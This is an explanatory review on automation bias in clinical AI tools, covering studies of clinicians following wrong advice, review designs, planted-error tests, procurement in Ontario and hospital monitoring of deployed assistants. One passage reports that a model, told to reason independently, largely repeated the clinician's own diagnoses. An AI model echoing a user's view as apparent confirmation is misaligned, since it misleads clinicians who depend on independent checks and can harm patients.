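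Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
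|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the cases right after a wrong suggestion. The experiment didn't test the radiologists without a suggestion, so if correct suggestions also improved their readings, the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated readings like these as a signal that needs confirmation.

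Neither imaging study tested record reading. A doctor who doubts a dose in a summary can check it against the record, but a radiologist who is unsure about a shadow has no document that settles the question. Clinicians may therefore be less likely to accept false facts about a record than false readings of an image. The imaging studies are a closer comparison for interpretive advice, such as a suggested diagnosis.

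*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers the Kenyan clinics that used GPT-4o in ordinary care in 2024. Reviewers found 115 pieces of harmful advice. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of them fully and 42 partly, and didn't act on the other 48 (42%).

The reviewers inferred this from the final notes, but a clinician may have had the same bad idea before reading the AI's output. Some of the harmful outputs also left out a critical diagnosis. A clinician could count as following such an output simply by missing the diagnosis too, which is a less visible form of automation bias.

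### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians don't simply copy what an assistant tells them. The largest test of whether they do is a Chinese trial of PreA, a chatbot that took each patient's history and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to the chatbot before their appointment or to go straight to the doctor. In total, 111 specialists in two hospitals used PreA.

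If specialists were copying these reports, their notes on the chatbot's patients should have differed from their notes on the others. A program the researchers trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing (F1 score of 0.57, P = 0.81). The researchers also found no significant differences when they compared the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. Yet 72 of the 111 specialists found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and most of them valued its diagnostic suggestions.

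This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is a limited test of whether doctors catch errors. The trial planted no errors. Copying would have been undetectable when a report matched what the doctor would have written anyway, and a few copied mistakes among hundreds of notes wouldn't have changed the overall pattern. The specialists also spoke to each patient after reading the report, and the reading took about 15 seconds on average. PreA based its reports on interviews with patients rather than on their records, so the specialists could check a report with the person who had supplied the information, a check that a summary of old notes lacks.

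A second Kenyan study found that clinicians often didn't follow good advice. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the same network of clinics, with 103 clinical officers (trained practitioners who aren't physicians) and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). A newer version of the tool read the officers' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

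Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those cases concerned sound advice, because only 82 alerts fell outside the 918 judged safe and appropriate.

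In the two Kenyan studies, clinicians fully adopted 22% of the harmful advice in 2024 and 19.5% of the red-alert advice in 2025, although more than nine-tenths of the red-alert advice was sound. If clinicians could tell good advice from bad, these figures would be far apart. The comparison is loose, because the tool had changed and the 2025 sample contained only critical alerts. Still, it suggests that clinicians have trouble telling the two apart, and that urging them to be more sceptical could deprive patients of some good advice.

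Clinical officers who had the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times those of colleagues without it. Treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of their colleagues' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to measure rare harms.

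Correct advice improves decisions in other settings too. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, an unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. These gains were much smaller than the loss from bad advice, but good advice should be far more common. Sánchez reports that AI support in a Swedish breast screening trial raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

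Whether a tool helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. With Jabbour and colleagues' figures for advice without explanations, the gains and losses would cancel out if the model gave biased output in about a fifth of cases:

2.9 × (1 − share biased) = 11.3 × share biased

This gives a share of 2.9 / 14.2, or 20%. The calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes that clinicians react the same way whatever mix of correct and incorrect advice they get, and that all errors matter equally. It shows why a tool can be useful in practice even if its results look alarming in a study with errors in half of the cases.

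The gains have been harder to obtain for open-ended diagnosis. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Wu and colleagues later found a clearer benefit with GPT-5.4.

### Measured loss of skill

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only while they can still do the task without it. The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the live video. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted such a system. After they had used it routinely, the rate in examinations done without it fell to 22.4%.

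If AI use caused the whole drop, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without it. The study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the difference. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from reading a chart. A doctor who stops reading full records might lose practice at finding what a summary left out, but the colonoscopy figures can't show how much or how soon.

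## Designing a review step that catches errors

An instruction to "review the output" leaves each clinician to decide what to check. In the children's emergency department trial, clinicians who decided for themselves removed most invented facts but left in most wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital can decide more of what gets checked in advance, through its rules and the design of the screen. Researchers have tested few of these rules and designs on record summaries, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as diagnosis.

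### Matching the check to the risk

How much checking an output needs depends on what the clinician will do with it and how easily an error would show.

| Level of review | When it fits | Example for Ruth Adler | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source once | A single fact, with little depending on it | The date of her last heart ultrasound | The assistant has found an older report |
| Check every statement | Text that will enter the record or go to another clinician | Her discharge summary | It is slow and doesn't reveal omissions |
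| Read the record first | Advice that would change treatment, or a summary before a risky procedure | A suggestion to lower her furosemide dose | It uses up most of the time saved |

The same fact can need different levels of review, depending on the decision. A glance at Mrs Adler's ejection fraction is enough for a doctor choosing which clinic should see her. A doctor who is about to stop a heart drug because of that number should open the report and look for a newer one.

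Some statements in a long document deserve attention first. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often corrected names, doses and details of tests and procedures. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* recommends checking the order of events, descriptions of place and how an injury happened. In the Kenyan clinics, misread drug names and abbreviations were the largest identified group of hallucinations. A reviewer's checklist for a discharge summary could therefore start with doses, sides of the body, dates and expanded abbreviations.

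These findings show where errors and edits occur, but not whether reviewers with a list catch more errors. A list may also draw attention away from anything that isn't on it.

### Links from each claim to its source

A link to the original passage makes checking faster. Duke's assistant, Scout, shows the passage from the note on an "evidence card". Participants in its trial saved time even though they had to verify their answers.

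Scout's links didn't seem to make participants overconfident. Gao and colleagues report that participants rated their own performance about five points worse out of 100 when they used Scout, although the graders found no loss of quality. But the trial didn't test Scout without links, so it can't show whether the links helped anyone find an error.

The most direct evidence on how links affect trust comes from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the sources could also mislead them:

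| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This doesn't prove that the source changed their minds. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, and the second row covers only 48 decisions. The study also had no comparison group without links.

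The danger is probably smaller for facts in a patient's record, because anyone can see whether a report gives an ejection fraction of 40% or 60%, without the judgement needed to decide whether a guideline supports a diagnosis.

Links to a record can also mislead when the linked note is out of date. Some of the unsupported claims that Duke found by hand came from older notes that newer findings had contradicted. A doctor who opened the older note would find text that matched the claim. The screen should show the date of each source and any newer entry on the same subject.

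The software should also take its links from the documents it retrieved, not from the model's memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested three models that were told to cite a research paper for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different paper identifiers, of which only 15.3% were clinically relevant. Most belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, so a reader who checked only that each paper existed would have missed the error.

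When a summary expands an abbreviation, quoting the original wording may be more useful than linking to it. If the summary reads "pulmonary embolism (note: 'small PE on the right')", the reader can see without clicking that "pulmonary embolism" is a guess at what "PE" means.

### Checking by machine before anyone reads the draft

Software can remove some errors before the draft reaches a clinician. One approach is to have a model check the text in a separate step. Grolleau and colleagues built this into Stanford's MedAgentBrief:

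1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. It works through the remaining notes in date order, adds what matters and tags each new statement with its source.
3. A final pass looks for claims without support and corrects them, and the software turns the tags into links.

Physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of the tool's drafts. The pilot didn't compare drafts with and without the final pass, so that step's effect is unknown.

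*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) divides summarization among four components. The first selects sentences from the record, and the second writes a draft. The third scores each sentence of the draft by how much the model drew on the source while writing it and by whether the source implies it. The fourth rewrites only the doubtful sentences. On two public datasets, this produced more faithful summaries than writing in a single pass. However, the first component keeps only a fixed share of the source sentences, so it can cause omissions.

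Fixed rules work well for checking numbers, dates and sides of the body. A rule can compare "60%" in the draft with the latest ultrasound value, check a dose against the current order, or flag "left" where the report has "right". Rules take little computing power and give the same result every time. They fail when a fact appears only in free text, or when two documents disagree and both look valid.

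Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested two kinds of check in a simulation. Six AI agents wrote documents such as notes for cancer meetings, using 48 invented cases. Most cases also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The team first added 11 rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited report was current and belonged to the right examination. They then added a model that checked each entry against the sources.

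| Safeguards | Attempts with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a model checker | 13.2% |

The two checks together removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. In the versions with a misleading document, 17.4% of attempts ended in a serious error despite both checks. The agents had usually opened that document, and 58% of their wrong statements in these versions cited it, so a reader who followed the link would have found a real letter that supported the wrong statement.

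Of 595 blocked entries, 404 (68%) were false alarms because the entries were correct. The agents dealt with these themselves, but if a hospital sent every flag to a clinician, about two in three would waste the clinician's time. Flags from Duke's judge were wrong about as often. When the team tried a larger model as the checker for two of the agents, serious errors didn't fall further. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that human reviewers concentrate on what the safeguards can't verify, such as conflicts between plausible sources.

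### Showing values without the model

The surest way to prevent a model from changing a number is to withhold the number from it. Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University in Taiwan use Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft nurses' handover notes. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that when they tested the model on organising patients' vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, it sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded.

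The team tightened the instructions to forbid new values and required a nurse to review every note. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs. The nursing software now displays the recorded values directly. The hospitals kept the model for narrative text such as radiology reports, where they found it more reliable.

Chen and colleagues give no rate for these errors, so the size of the risk is unclear. But the change adds little work, because a temperature copied from a fixed field needs no check for hallucination. The same is true of laboratory values, medicine orders and the allergy list. The published instructions also have the model mark laboratory results as high or low, which ordinary software can do by comparing two numbers.

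Direct display reproduces any wrong entry, and it can't show a value that exists only in free text, as ejection fractions often do. The reader also has to connect the numbers. Mrs Adler's doctor would see her creatinine and her furosemide dose in separate boxes and might not notice that one rose after the other.

### Withholding doubtful output

Software can hide any part of its output that it flags as possibly wrong and leave that question to the clinician. Developers usually assume that the clinician will then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

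Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no AI for the first three. For the other six, an AI model estimated how likely each condition was. Three of these cases included predictions that the researchers had identified as potentially harmful, and nearly all of those predictions were wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

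| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought overtreatment back to its normal level, but undertreatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

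Experience with decision-support tools may help. The rate of untreated conditions rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, which may explain the difference.

A real system would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions are wrong.

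Silently deleting a doubtful sentence from a summary replaces a possible false statement with an omission, which is harder to notice. It seems safer to put a note in its place, such as "Ejection fraction: reports disagree, see March 2026 and May 2021," so the reader knows there is something to look up. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this kind of note.

### Who forms a view first

Clinicians who reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared this order with seeing the AI's conclusion first, in a study of 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed a case, and the model then wrote a synthesis that set out where they agreed and disagreed.

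Everett and colleagues found a diagnostic accuracy of 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician went first and 75% when clinicians used conventional resources. Both orders improved accuracy, but the difference between them is too small to show which is better. *AI Consilium* (2026), which compares several such trials, adds that the collaboration did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

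When the clinician went first, the AI model often repeated the clinician's thinking despite instructions to reason independently, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses fully matched the clinician's first three 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. A clinician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. To avoid this, the software can run the model before giving it the clinician's opinion, and hide the model's answer until the clinician has recorded their own.

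Forming a view first only partly protects reviewers from the AI's errors. The dermatology physicians had all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and many still abandoned a correct one.

Having doctors form their own view before they see the assistant's output makes most sense for advice, where the doctor may already know the patient. With record reading, a doctor would have to read ten years of notes to form a view of them, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. The doctor could instead write down the few facts on which the decision depends and look those up in the record before reading the summary, although this compromise is untested.

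### Training and planted errors

Training alone is a weak safeguard. Twenty hours of it didn't stop the physicians in Pakistan from being misled by faulty advice. Practice on real mistakes may work better, because general warnings don't show staff which errors they tend to miss.

A hospital can test how well its review step works by planting errors in drafts and counting how many reviewers catch. The evidence for this method comes from experiments rather than routine use in hospitals. In one experiment, primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in replies to patients. A sensible test would use practice copies of real drafts and the time limits of a normal shift. It would include an outdated dose, a wrong side of the body, a wrong abbreviation and an omission, and would show reviewers the answers straight afterwards.

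Tests with planted errors measure a department's catch rate more reliably than an individual reviewer's. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Ten errors per person would be far too few to judge anyone. Staff who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual, so the measured rate is probably a best case.

Planting errors in live drafts would be more realistic, but the software would have to remove each one before the clinician could sign. If the software missed one, the patient's record would contain an error that the hospital had planted.

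Inexperienced staff may need this practice most. When Song and colleagues audited 50 AI drafts of emergency discharge notes, they found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single error is weak evidence, but the test would be easy to repeat with more errors.

### Finding what is missing

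Source links and claim checkers both start from the statements in the draft. If the draft doesn't mention the spot on Mrs Adler's lung, neither will alert the reviewer to the omission.

Epocrates reports that many of the omissions in the MedAgentBrief pilot were events that happened after the software had written the draft overnight. Others were laboratory or pathology results stored outside the notes, or details that the model hadn't treated as important. The software can list everything added to the record since the draft, and developers can connect the missing data sources, but omissions that occur because the model doesn't treat a detail as important are the hardest to deal with.

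**A required-item list** helps by setting out in advance what the output must cover. The Taiwanese handover notes, for example, have a fixed section for each subject, and the instructions tell the model to write "No surgical records available" or a similar sentence if it finds nothing. Nurses then have a statement to question rather than a blank section. The forms in Duke's trial also had set questions and were more complete, which suggests that such lists help.

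A reviewer's checklist should cover what the AI tends to leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists social circumstances, normal findings and patient-reported symptoms as the content scribes omitted most often. For a discharge summary, the doctors who will take over the patient's care are well placed to choose the items, since they have to deal with any omissions. The list should be short, or staff will stop reading it. It can't cover unexpected details, such as a rare anaesthetic reaction mentioned in a 1998 letter.

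**A second search of the record** can find some of what the list misses. A separate run of the model asks specific questions, such as whether any scan report recommends a follow-up that nobody has ordered, and compares the answers with the draft. It should use a different search method from the first run, or it may miss the same documents. Queries at Stanford cost $0.16 on average, so a few extra questions per patient are affordable. Their accuracy is less certain, since the better of the two fact-listing methods that Fox and colleagues tested failed to flag nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

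Doctors may overlook the same facts as the model. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts and looked at notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. They take this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety. It could also mean that reviewers won't notice when a draft omits a fact they wouldn't have written down themselves, which is a reason to put the important facts on a list.

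### Errors left and minutes spent

The catch rates from the children's emergency trial can be used to compare these designs. Clinicians in the trial removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions and corrected 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. At those rates, reviewing a set of drafts with 100 errors of each type would leave about 18 additions and 73 wrong expansions.

Now suppose a machine check runs first and removes 80% of the additions and 50% of the wrong expansions. These are assumptions, not measurements. If clinicians then catch the same share of what remains, the errors left are:

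- additions: 100 × 0.20 × 4/22 = about 4
- wrong expansions: 100 × 0.50 × 16/22 = about 36

The calculation treats the two checks as independent, which is optimistic. The machine may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, and clinicians who know software has checked the text may read it less carefully. The fourth row of the table assumes clinicians catch only half their usual share of errors. The last row replaces the machine check with a screen that shows the original abbreviation beside each expansion, and assumes clinicians then correct 80% of the wrong expansions.

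| Review design | Additions left | Wrong expansions left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Clinician alone | 18 | 73 | 91 |
| Machine check, then clinician | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Machine check, then a less careful clinician | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| Clinician who sees the original abbreviations | 18 | 20 | 38 |

Under these assumptions, one small change to the screen helps about as much as a general claim checker, because it addresses the errors clinicians miss most. A hospital needs to know how often its own clinicians catch each kind of error to tell where such a change would help. None of these designs addresses omissions.

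Checking also takes time. A summary might have 60 statements, three of them wrong. A machine that flags 80% of wrong statements and 6% of correct ones, the false-alarm rate in Duke's small sample, would flag about six statements, more than half of them false alarms. At 20 seconds per statement, a clinician would need about two minutes to check the flagged ones, compared with 20 minutes to check all 60.

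Whether two minutes is affordable depends on what the tool saves:

- Scout saved 3.6 minutes per case, including the time participants spent on verification.
- MedAgentBrief saved up to 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, and Epocrates reports that the saving could be due to chance.
- The Taiwanese nurses finished each patient's handover note about one minute sooner, although the comparison rests on a single month of earlier data.

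Two more minutes would still leave some time saved with Scout, but would use up most of the time saved with MedAgentBrief and take the nurses more time than they had saved. But a handover note is shorter than a discharge summary, so it would produce fewer flags.

When a document is short, checking an AI draft can soon take as long as writing the document from scratch. In the Kyoto trial, Takayama and colleagues found that doctors needed about seven and a half minutes to write a discharge summary from scratch but only about three for a referral. That may be why the AI drafts seemed to save time only on the summaries, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital might still want AI drafts of referrals for their quality, but it shouldn't expect them to save time.

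## Testing before launch and monitoring in use

Reviewers miss some errors, so a hospital needs to know how many errors its assistant makes in the first place. Published rates are a poor guide to this, and the rate can change after launch, whenever the vendor updates the model or clinicians change how they write notes. A hospital can find and track its own rate in seven steps:

1. Define the task, the users and the errors that matter most.
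2. Build a test set from local records, with answers that clinicians have agreed on.
3. Run the assistant silently on live records, without showing its output to the staff treating the patients.
4. Compare the results with limits fixed beforehand.
5. Launch in stages.
6. Monitor the tool in use.
7. Pause it when a result crosses a line that the hospital drew before launch.

Stanford has published an account of how it did most of this for ChatEHR.

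### A test set from local records

A task can be tested only if it is specific enough to have a right answer, and "Summarise the record" is too vague. For a task such as "List the current medicines and doses of a patient arriving at the heart-failure clinic", two clinicians can write down the answer separately, and a third can decide if they disagree.

ChatEHR's automations are tasks of this kind. For each one, Stanford keeps a reference set that holds the patients' identifiers, the part of the record to use, the instruction to the model and the answers clinicians settled on. The chat window is harder to test because, as Shah and colleagues concluded, no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use. They did test summaries before launch, because surveys and the logs of Stanford's earlier chat site suggested that users would ask for them often.

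A random sample of patients shows how well the assistant handles ordinary records. The hospital also needs a group of difficult cases, such as very long records, scanned letters and questions whose answers aren't in the record. It should report results for the two groups separately, because a combined error rate wouldn't describe either one.

Some faults appear only in local data. During the pilot at Saint-Luc in Brussels, a doctor complained that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology results. The hospital's data interface hadn't indexed the pathology results correctly. According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Saint-Luc tests each new model on its own standard tasks and on MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions. MedQA could not have revealed the indexing fault because it doesn't use the hospital's records.

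The final test should use different records from those the team used to tune the assistant. Stanford chose ChatEHR's standing instruction from three candidates by asking five questions about each of 10 patients, and one physician scored the 150 answers. That is a sensible way to choose the wording, but the winner's score on those 10 patients would probably overstate how well it would do on others.

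### When accuracy hardly counts in a purchase

Hospitals that buy an assistant need these tests as much as hospitals that build one. Ontario shows what can happen when a buyer runs a test and then gives the result little weight. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 ambient scribes for healthcare providers to buy. It had sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and clinicians had assessed the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the approved products:

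| Problem in the test notes | Approved products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content, such as a referral or blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Missed mental-health issues, or key details of them, in both tests | 6 |

Every approved product made at least one kind of error. They passed because the accuracy of their notes was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). A vendor needed 371 points in total but no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

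The vendors also ran the recordings on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. The Auditor General describes this as a risk but reports no case of it.

Two recordings are too few to measure an error rate. A scribe that makes a serious error in one note out of ten would have an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of making no serious errors in either test. The results can therefore show that the products make mistakes, but they are a weak basis for ranking the products.

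The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias. Supply Ontario refused, saying the existing balance of mandatory and scored requirements was appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, require the results of bias tests and consider live demonstrations. The Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, including one to validate vendors' test results, but the recommendations on scribes were addressed to Supply Ontario.

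A buyer of a record-reading assistant can avoid the same mistake by requiring a minimum accuracy score, however well the product scores on other measures, and by watching it run on the hospital's own records. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, also advises buyers to ask whose data the developer used for testing and whether the hospitals already using the product have similar patients. His advice, reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), is about AI devices in general.

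Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has delayed 50 Epic AI features and plans to introduce them gradually, with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Waiting doesn't make a feature safer, and it postpones any benefit, but no hospital could test 50 features properly at once. Reviewing 100 outputs from each, at ten minutes per output, would take more than 800 hours.

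### Silent running on live records

In a silent test, the assistant processes the records of current patients and stores its output, while clinicians work as before. Software engineers call this a shadow deployment. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a guide to running AI in organisations of all kinds, describes how the team then uses the measured results to decide whether to move the new version forward or withdraw it.

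Live records differ from the completed records in a test set. At seven in the morning, some notes are unsigned, some results are pending and letters from other hospitals may not have arrived. A test on completed records would not have shown that MedAgentBrief's overnight drafts missed later events. A silent run also exposes technical faults before doctors encounter them. In the first week of the Saint-Luc pilot, doctors trying out the assistant found that it sometimes failed to retrieve documents.

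Reviewers then compare a sample of the stored outputs with what the record contained at the time. They need a rule for when a silent output mentions something the patient's doctors seem to have overlooked. If it mentions a spot on Ruth Adler's lung, for example, someone has to tell her doctors, even though this interferes with the test.

A silent test can't show whether clinicians would catch the errors, because clinicians don't see the output. A hospital has to test that in the next stage, for example by planting errors in practice drafts.

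### How many clean outputs are enough

A clean review of 100 summaries still leaves room for a serious-error rate of about 3%, and a short calculation gives the limit for a sample of any size. If each summary has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n summaries is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

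(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is an upper 95% confidence bound. The third column below assumes that reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, which doubles the bound. The last column assumes ten minutes per summary, about as long as physicians needed for the PDSQI-9 rating form.

| Summaries reviewed, no serious error found | Serious errors could be as common as | If reviewers notice half of them | Review time |
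|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.2% | 500 hours |

At a rate of 3%, a hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a month would have 30 serious errors in its drafts each month. To bring the upper bound on this rate down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs to review about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors, or about 4,700 if reviewers find one. This calculation also requires a random sample, because a hundred summaries of short, simple stays are weak evidence of how well the assistant summarizes ten years of notes.

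Few hospitals can spend 500 hours on review before launch, so most of the evidence on rare errors has to come from monitoring. A system in use can produce enough outputs for this. ChatEHR wrote roughly 7,100 summaries in its first twelve weeks, or about 3,000 every five weeks. A model judge can screen them all, provided clinicians keep checking its judgments.

### Limits and a staged launch

The hospital should write down its error limits before anyone sees the test results, since a team that has worked on a tool for a year will be inclined to find its error rate acceptable. One workable limit is that serious errors are no more frequent in the assistant's drafts than in summaries by the hospital's own doctors, when the same reviewers check both without knowing which is which.

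Stanford's chat tool reached its users in three stages:

- **January to June 2025:** the pilot grew from 15 users to about 150, who held 3,000 sessions. Developers added features that users asked for, such as a choice of time range.
- **July and August 2025:** the team checked 447 summaries from a month of real use and presented the pilot's findings to the hospital's leaders.
- **September 2025:** the leaders agreed, and the hospital-wide launch followed.

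Shah and colleagues don't give an error rate that would have stopped the launch. The leaders approved the launch when summaries averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each, as counted by a model judge, and relied on users to verify the output. That may have been reasonable, but without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how high the error rate would have had to be for Stanford to delay.

Saint-Luc also introduces model changes in stages. A network of physicians from several specialties tries the new version in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital then releases it to everyone or rejects it. Physicians in such a network tend to be keen on the technology, so they may get better results than their colleagues would.

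A staged launch can also show whether the tool helps, which most pilots don't. A hospital that can't start everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which wards go first, then compare them with the wards still waiting. This makes the rollout a randomised trial at little extra cost.

### How Stanford monitors ChatEHR

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) defines the three categories that Stanford uses in its monitoring. System integrity means that the software runs without faults and that changes to the hospital's other computer systems haven't disrupted it. Performance means that the output stays accurate as medical practice and the data change. Impact means that the tool still benefits clinicians or patients.

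| Heading | Fixed tasks | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, failed requests, delays; repeat extraction of reference records | Response times, errors, time-outs, numbers of users and sessions |
| Performance | Results on the reference set; whether clinicians agree with the output | Common tasks, users' ratings, claim checks on a sample of summaries |
| Impact | Follow-up of flagged patients, time saved, use of the output, cost | Estimated time saved, cost |

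**Fixed tasks** are easier to test and monitor. Whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model, Stanford reruns the reference set and uses the new scores to choose the next model. From time to time, it also extracts some of the reference patients' data again and compares it with the original copy. If the data differs, either the retrieval software or the way staff document care has changed, so changing the model wouldn't help. Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts on live output to the reference set, so the set grows with use.

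Each task needs its own standard. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions they gave feedback on. For a tool that looks for infections after surgery, the target is only 10%, because Stanford designed it to miss as few infections as possible and accepts many false alarms. Agreement rates cover only the patients a tool flags. To find the ones it misses, someone has to check a sample of unflagged patients or rely on the reference set.

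A tool can also perform well but have little effect on care. Only 20% of the patients whom the hospice tool flagged and clinicians confirmed were then referred for inpatient hospice care. A team that tracked only accuracy would miss this.

No reference set covers everything users ask in open chat, so Stanford starts from the logs of their queries. Software groups the queries by task and found 849 groups in the first twelve weeks. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched one in MedHELM, the collection of medical benchmarks that had helped Stanford choose its models. Two clinicians reviewed 100 queries and agreed with the software's choice of medical task for 73.5% of them on average, so any error rate for a particular task is approximate.

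The model judge checks only the summaries in a 10% sample of conversations, and summaries made up 30% of the responses in the autumn sample. It does not check the other 70%, mostly answers to specific questions, so a wrong answer about a patient's last chemotherapy would be discovered only if a user reported it.

The chat's monitoring is weakest on impact. Stanford values the time saved at about $2.2 million a year, but this assumes each query saves ten minutes, a figure nobody measured. Scout's measured saving was 3.6 minutes for a whole case.

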